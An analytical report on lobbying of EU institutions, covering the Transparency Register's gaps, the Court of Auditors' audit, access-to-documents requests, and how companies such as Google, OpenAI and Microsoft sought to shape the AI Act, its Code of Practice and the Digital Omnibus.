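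Comparing companies with each other avoids part of the problem, since all of them have commercial interests. The Dutch trade publication Emerce compared companies' meetings with the Commission from 2025 to September 2026. American companies averaged 5.5 meetings each and European ones 2.4, according to Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*. American companies made up 9 per cent of the companies and had 19 per cent of the meetings. OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic were among the American companies with the most meetings. Leaving out American groups with a European registered address, such as Google, cuts the ratio of American to European meetings per company from 2.3 to 1.6. Company size may explain part of the remaining difference, since a large company has more products that EU law affects.

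In October 2026 Transparency International accused two EU politicians of giving American companies and organisations privileged access during a reform to cut red tape, while barely consulting small firms and civil society. The Commission disputes this (Verstl 2026, *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*). The criticism about small firms is harder to answer, because they also have to comply with the rules.

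Some NGOs still get many meetings. In the *Financial Times* count, the environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment had 431 and 410, well ahead of Google. Transport & Environment says it now finds it harder to meet MEPs from the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, but a reader could not tell that from its total.

### The Court of Auditors' report

The European Court of Auditors examined the register in a 2024 special report. The audit covered 2019 to 2022 and took account of developments up to September 2023, so it predates both changes to the publication rules. The auditors tested the data of all 12,653 registrants and looked closely at 100 entries that seemed risky. They concluded that the 2021 agreement broadly meets the OECD's principles for lobbying rules, but that gaps in practice make lobbying less transparent.

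The largest gap was that none of the three institutions required lobbyists to register before meeting staff below director-general, which left most officials outside the rule. The institutions also had few internal controls for checking whether even senior officials followed it. By contrast, Germany's register covers the staff of members of its parliament, on the assumption that a lobbyist's message to them will reach the members.

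The institutions' definitions of a meeting exclude chance encounters, unplanned phone calls and emails, so a lobbyist can press a case through them without any record in the published data.

Enforcement was weak too. The Secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year, nearly all because they had failed a quality check or had not updated their entries. Only six removals followed complaints and investigations, and one of those registrants was barred from registering again. In Germany a lobbyist who deliberately breaks the registration rules can be fined up to €50,000, and in Ireland the maximum penalty is two years in prison.

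The auditors also found that 1,207 of the 3,529 organisations registered as NGOs and similar bodies, about a third, said they represented their own or their members' interests, which meant they did not have to disclose their funding.

The auditors made four recommendations, and each institution replied in writing:

| Recommendation | Commission | Parliament | Council secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
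| 1a. Common definition of a meeting | Accepts | Partly accepts | Partly accepts |
| 1b. Directors and above meet only registrants | Rejects | Partly accepts | Rejects |
| 2. Publish unscheduled meetings where lobbying took place | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3. Check every registrant within three years, verify EU grants and declared interests, record all checks | Accepts | Accepts in part | Accepts in part |
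| 4. Better website, with linked meetings and past entries | Accepts | Accepts | Mostly accepts |

The European Commission, replying to the auditors in *EU Transparency Register* (2024), defended limiting the meeting rule to its most senior people as "proportionate and efficient". Later that year it extended the rule to heads of unit, a lower level than the auditors had asked for. Parliament did the same for its own managers in 2025, but the Council's rule still goes no lower than directors-general.

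All three rejected the second recommendation. The Commission and Parliament said that a duty to publish chance encounters would be hard or impossible to enforce, which is fair. The Council of the European Union (2024) added that such a duty might encourage lobbyists to deregister and rely on unscheduled meetings. This is less convincing, because unscheduled meetings already require neither registration nor publication, so a duty to publish them would make that route less attractive.

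### Where the revision stands

The 2021 agreement required the institutions to review it by July 2025, and campaigners saw the review as a chance to change the rules. They already had some of what they wanted by then, because the Commission's 2024 decision had extended the rules to heads of unit. Parliament had asked for this when it approved the agreement, as Parltrack records. Daniel Freund, a Green MEP, welcomed the decision but wanted all Commission staff who deal with political matters to be banned from meeting unregistered lobbyists. Transparency International wants stricter rules on whom MEPs and their staff may meet. The larger demand is still for a binding law with penalties.

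The institutions have several objections to this. The Commission says it isn't clear that national systems with fines get better compliance than a voluntary register with incentives. This is a fair objection, because the auditors listed the maximum penalties in four countries without showing how often anyone pays them. The European Parliament (2024) says MEPs cannot legally be obliged to meet only registrants, because elected members must be free to carry out their mandate as they choose. That objection wouldn't apply to a law that required lobbyists to register, as Germany's does for anyone who lobbies its parliament, because MEPs would remain free to meet whomever they liked. The harder obstacle is probably that the treaties provide no clear legal basis for such a law.

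For the review, the Secretariat drew up a survey of how the agreement was working. The Management Board endorsed it on 21 May 2025, noting that the register worked well. The Council of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025) reports that the member states' delegates agreed on 20 June that there was "no need to revise" the agreement, and asks their ambassadors to confirm this. Any improvements would be made within the existing rules.

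The Transparency Register site lists minutes, recommendations and stakeholders' positions from a high-level working group on revising the register, all dated 3 November 2025. They are probably old papers that the register's staff uploaded again. The Council of the European Union's *Report of the GSC on the review process of the Transparency Register* (2013) describes October 2013 meetings of a working group with almost the same name, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2013) reported in December that 30 recommendations had just appeared on the register's website. That group's work came before the 2014 agreement. The papers from the 2025 review are the survey and the board's minutes, which the site dates 3 July 2025.

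The 2021 agreement remains in force unchanged. In June 2026, Freund (2026) was still objecting to the lack of a legal duty to register.

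## Finding out what lobbyists asked for and whether they got it

The published record of a meeting usually includes a subject, such as "AI Act", but rarely includes what the lobbyist wanted. To find that out, an investigator needs the letters, position papers and proposed amendments that companies send to officials. These come from access-to-documents requests, public consultations, leaks and, less obviously, the German parliament's lobby register.

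### Where to find the papers

Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission, Parliament and Council for documents they hold, including letters from companies. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15. If it refuses or does not reply, the applicant has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider, and can then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court. Common reasons for refusal are to protect a company's commercial interests or a decision that officials are still making. A public interest in disclosure can override either reason.

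Requests often take longer in practice. In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked who had taken part in drafting the Code of Practice and what they had submitted. The correspondence is on AsktheEU, a website for making such requests in public. The Commission extended its deadline from 8 to 29 January, missed it, and on 10 February asked Carvalho to cut the request to 15 documents. Carvalho replied that this limit had no basis in EU law, and the Commission later sent three batches of files. The correspondence shows roughly what the Commission holds: 427 submissions from before the drafting began, and 354, 229 and 158 general feedback forms on the three drafts. A request for named companies' forms on one draft would be much harder to call excessive.

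A blanket refusal to release a document is worth challenging. When the Commission refused to give a journalist a risk report by the social media platform X, the European Ombudswoman found it unreasonable to presume that the whole report was secret without assessing it, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*.

Consultation replies are quicker to get, since the Commission publishes them online under the organisation's name. But companies write them knowing anyone can read them. Leaked papers can be franker, though readers often depend on the excerpts a campaign group or newspaper chose to publish.

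Germany's register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government. Lobbyists must file their main position papers, with the date and the recipients. Because German ministries help decide Germany's position in the Council, the register contains many papers on EU law. Its financial figures are also more precise than those in the EU register. In Lobbyregister's *Google Germany GmbH* (2025), the company declares between €1,190,001 and €1,200,000 for 2024, a range €10,000 wide, and lists 19 regulatory projects.

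*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page attack on the Code's second draft, shows how to use it. The paper doesn't name an author, but its reference number, SG2503310326, also appears on the Lobbyregister page for one of those 19 projects, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Google Germany sent the paper to the Finance Ministry on 17 February 2025 and later filed it. This identifies only the sender, and someone else could have drafted the text, but it's reasonable to treat it as Google's position. The page lists five more Google papers on the Code, ranging from one page for members of the Bundestag to 102 pages for the economics ministry.

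The paper hardly mentions Google's own business. It warns of burdens on carmakers, chemical firms, banks and insurers, industries that a German finance minister would probably care about more. It also contains specific requests that a reader can check against later drafts. Google wanted the duty to check the copyright status of datasets limited to "reasonable efforts", and it opposed mandatory risk assessments by third parties.

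### General-purpose AI, 2022–23

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, which left unclear how to treat models with no fixed use. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, from February 2023, uses documents the group obtained to describe how Google, Microsoft and others lobbied against rules for such models. By then Parliament and the Council had both postponed the question and narrowed the definition of AI, and the group counted this as a win for the companies. But in June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on the makers of these models, which shows how a study that ends halfway through a law's passage can easily overstate a lobbyist's success.

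OpenAI made a narrower request in a seven-page paper that it sent to officials in September 2022 and that *Time* magazine obtained and published the following June. The company objected to an amendment that could have classified ChatGPT or the image generator Dall-E as "high-risk" because people might mistake their output for human work. It argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. Parliament's text left such systems out of the high-risk category and gave them transparency duties instead.

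OpenAI got what it asked for, but Microsoft and Google had been lobbying in the same direction. The amendment would also have put a program that writes birthday cards in the same class as one that screens job applicants, and MEPs could have dropped it for that reason alone.

Governments pushed hardest against binding rules for foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper asking instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. Observers linked the French position to Mistral AI and the German one to Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg firm with money from Bosch and SAP. American companies also lobbied governments, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained 134 pages of amendments that Meta had sent them. The group described the large member states as under pressure from Big Tech "and their own industry". France and Germany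 also had their own motive, since each wanted a national AI champion.

Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, later became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in the company. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives criticised Parliament's version of the Act. An investigator who searched only the Transparency Register would miss most of this. The register lists organisations, has no field for a lobbyist's previous government job, and doesn't cover conversations between a company and a ministry in Paris.

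People also move from business into the institutions. In 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy. In Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, campaigners object to his board positions and his shares in AI companies and want the Commission to cancel the appointment. The inquiry is not a finding against him. The Transparency Register would be little help here either, because officials are supposed to disclose such interests in their own declarations.

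The December 2023 deal rejected the three governments' main demand. It imposed binding duties on all providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy, and required providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks as well. But it also made a code of practice the main way to show compliance, which is close to part of what the governments wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the result severely watered down. That is fair compared with Parliament's text, but the result is far stricter than the three governments' paper.

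### The Code of Practice, 2024–25

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission's AI Office. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, is the main investigation of the lobbying over it. The report draws on interviews and leaked papers, and was written before the final Code came out.

The Commission approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Model providers also got their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups, and 15 American companies made up almost half of the reported invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations took part in large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them but couldn't unmute or write in a chat. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

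Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the number of organisations, but the provider-only workshops gave developers better access. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet) reports that the Commission's spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had used the same channels. The workshops are hard to reconcile with his claim about channels. A better defence of them is that providers are expected under the Act to help draw up the Code, and the experts needed technical answers from the people who build the models. That wouldn't explain why, according to the campaigners' sources, other participants never got the minutes.

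The clearest demand concerned discrimination. The second draft listed systemic risks that providers had to assess, and had a weaker list of risks to consider. In papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the first list to the second. The third draft, in March 2025, made that change.

Identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or worked from the same template, but weaker evidence about why the drafters moved the item. Under the third draft, providers had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Both conditions come from the AI Act's own definition of systemic risk, though campaigners saw a loophole. A drafter who wanted to stay close to the law might have made the same change without reading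 either paper. But the definition was already in the Act when the drafters wrote the second draft, so something changed their minds between December and March, and the companies' papers arrived in that period.

The dataset rule matches the paper in the German register more closely. Google asked for "reasonable efforts" in February, and the third draft changed the duty to check third-party datasets into a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The phrase is common in legal drafting, so the match is suggestive at most.

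European businesses were unhappy with the drafts too. The German industry federation BDI, in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), objected to costly reporting duties, especially for industrial users of AI. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

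Companies also had leverage because the Code is voluntary. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue that the Commission measured success by American signatures, so companies could weaken the text by threatening not to sign. They also say that a few leading US firms had exclusive access to the latest version near the end of the process. Nemitz is a former Commission official, so the account deserves some weight, but it is an opinion piece and both authors wanted a stronger Code.

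The final Code of July 2025 names four systemic risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, though providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. On copyright, the Code entirely drops the duty to check third-party datasets, so Google got more than it had asked for. But providers must take technical measures to prevent infringing output. The Code also still requires outside evaluators for the most powerful models, with some exceptions, so Google lost on that point. Google still signed the Code, as did Microsoft, but Meta refused.

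Bitkom (2025), the German digital association, welcomed the final Code as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but still complained that its testing duties were broad and vague.

### The dispute over the contractors

The AI Office hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS to help with the drafting. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All five Big Tech companies were paying members of CEPS.

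These ties don't prove that the contractors changed the Code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said the ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that it matters whether the contractors declared them. Insiders described the work as organising meetings, handling communications and collecting questions. But they also said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, and a biased summary could do real harm without outsiders noticing. Comparing the summaries with the original feedback forms would test for bias.

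Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the Ombudsman in June 2025. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules. It is unclear how the case ended. The case is easy to confuse with two other complaints. One, from an MEP, concerned possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code and is the subject of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The other, from Corporate Europe Observatory, concerned technical standards for AI.

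### The pause campaign and the Digital Omnibus

In the spring of 2025 the US government pressed the Commission to pause the AI Act. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems by about 16 months.

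Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) sets the Commission's proposals beside industry papers, many of them public consultation replies. The comparison dates from January 2026, before Parliament and the Council changed the proposals. They reached a deal on the AI Act part in May:

| Subject | Industry's request | Commission's proposal | May 2026 deal |
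|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards are ready | Link to standards, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Registering systems that a company itself has judged not high-risk | DOT Europe: no duty to register | Delete the duty | Keep the duty |
| Using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Google: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allow it beyond high-risk systems | Allow it only where strictly necessary |

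The industry got the delay it wanted but lost on registration, the request that the Commission's proposal had matched most closely. Someone who relied only on the January comparison would have counted both as wins.

BDI, like Big Tech, wanted the delay. In *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, it asked for at least 24 more months, longer than the Commission offered. Its practical argument was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. That might have persuaded the Commission even if it had no interest in pleasing Google.

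The matches are more uneven on data protection, which is in a separate proposal. Google asked Germany to let companies refuse requests for personal data that would take "disproportionate effort" to answer. The Commission proposed letting them refuse when people "abuse" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Both changes would weaken the same article, but Google's depends on the effort a request takes, while the Commission's depends on the person's motive for making it. The German government had also lobbied for this change, and may have been passing on Google's demand or acting for its own reasons.

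The two groups acknowledge that the insurance industry's lobbying seems to have been decisive in the change on automated decisions, such as refusing a loan without human review. Insurance Europe had asked for almost exactly this change, whereas the Big Tech association CCIA had only complained about overlapping definitions. The admission makes the study more credible. It is also a reminder that a company can benefit from a change somebody else obtained.

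The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies and associations to respond. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not, and CCIA declined to comment, which doesn't mean they accept Corporate Europe Observatory's claims. DigitalEurope, Apple, TikTok and others rejected the Observatory's claims, but they were responding to a second report, on the planned Digital Fairness Act, so their statements aren't rebuttals of the Omnibus study.

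### From matching text to influence

*Copy, paste, govern*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and AlgorithmWatch, shows a much stronger match in a neighbouring area, data-centre regulation. It compares a Microsoft amendment with the rules the Commission adopted in 2024. Microsoft and DigitalEurope had proposed the same text, which would keep information on individual data centres confidential, and the Commission's version is nearly word for word the same. Two people are unlikely to write the same long legal sentence independently. The company therefore supplied the words, though officials may have used them because they already agreed with the proposal. None of the published matches on the AI Act is that close.

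Most of the AI Act evidence has a selection problem, because researchers start from a change in the law and look for a lobbyist who wanted it. Meta alone sent governments 134 pages of amendments, so somebody will have asked for almost any loosening of the rules. It would be fairer to list all of a company's demands before looking at the outcome. Google's two-page paper is short enough for this, and the few demands checked above already give a mixed result, with a clear win on datasets and a loss on outside evaluation.

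Political scientists have tried to do this on a larger scale. Heike Klüver, in *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), compared the consultation replies of 2,696 interest groups with the Commission's early plans and the final policies on 56 issues. Software placed each text on a scale according to its vocabulary. A group counted as successful if the final policy was closer to its position than the early plan had been:

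|final policy − group's position| < |early plan − group's position|

Suppose a company's position on a scale is 10, the plan is 4 and the final law is 6. The distance between the company's position and the text has fallen from 6 to 4, so the company counts as successful even if it did nothing. Klüver therefore also compared coalitions of groups on the same side, and found that those with more information, economic power and public support did better. This casts doubt on crediting one company with a result that a whole industry wanted.

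Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall (2015) studied the positions of over 1,000 organisations on 70 EU proposals from 2008 to 2010. Business was less successful than citizen groups, largely because it was often defending the status quo against a Commission and Parliament that wanted more regulation. This fits the original AI Act better than the Omnibus, where the Commission proposed loosening the existing rules and campaigners defended them.

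Aswin Suresh and colleagues (2023) used language software to link lobby groups' position papers to similar speeches by MEPs, and tested the links against published meetings and retweets. Their best method scored 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that similar language goes with real contact, though imperfectly. The similarity doesn't show who persuaded whom, since lobbyists often meet politicians who already agree with them.

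For the AI Act, the most useful evidence would be a dated series of drafts, the comments that arrived between them, and officials' notes on why they made each change. The Commission holds hundreds of comments on the Code's drafts, so a good first step would be to request those on a single disputed clause.
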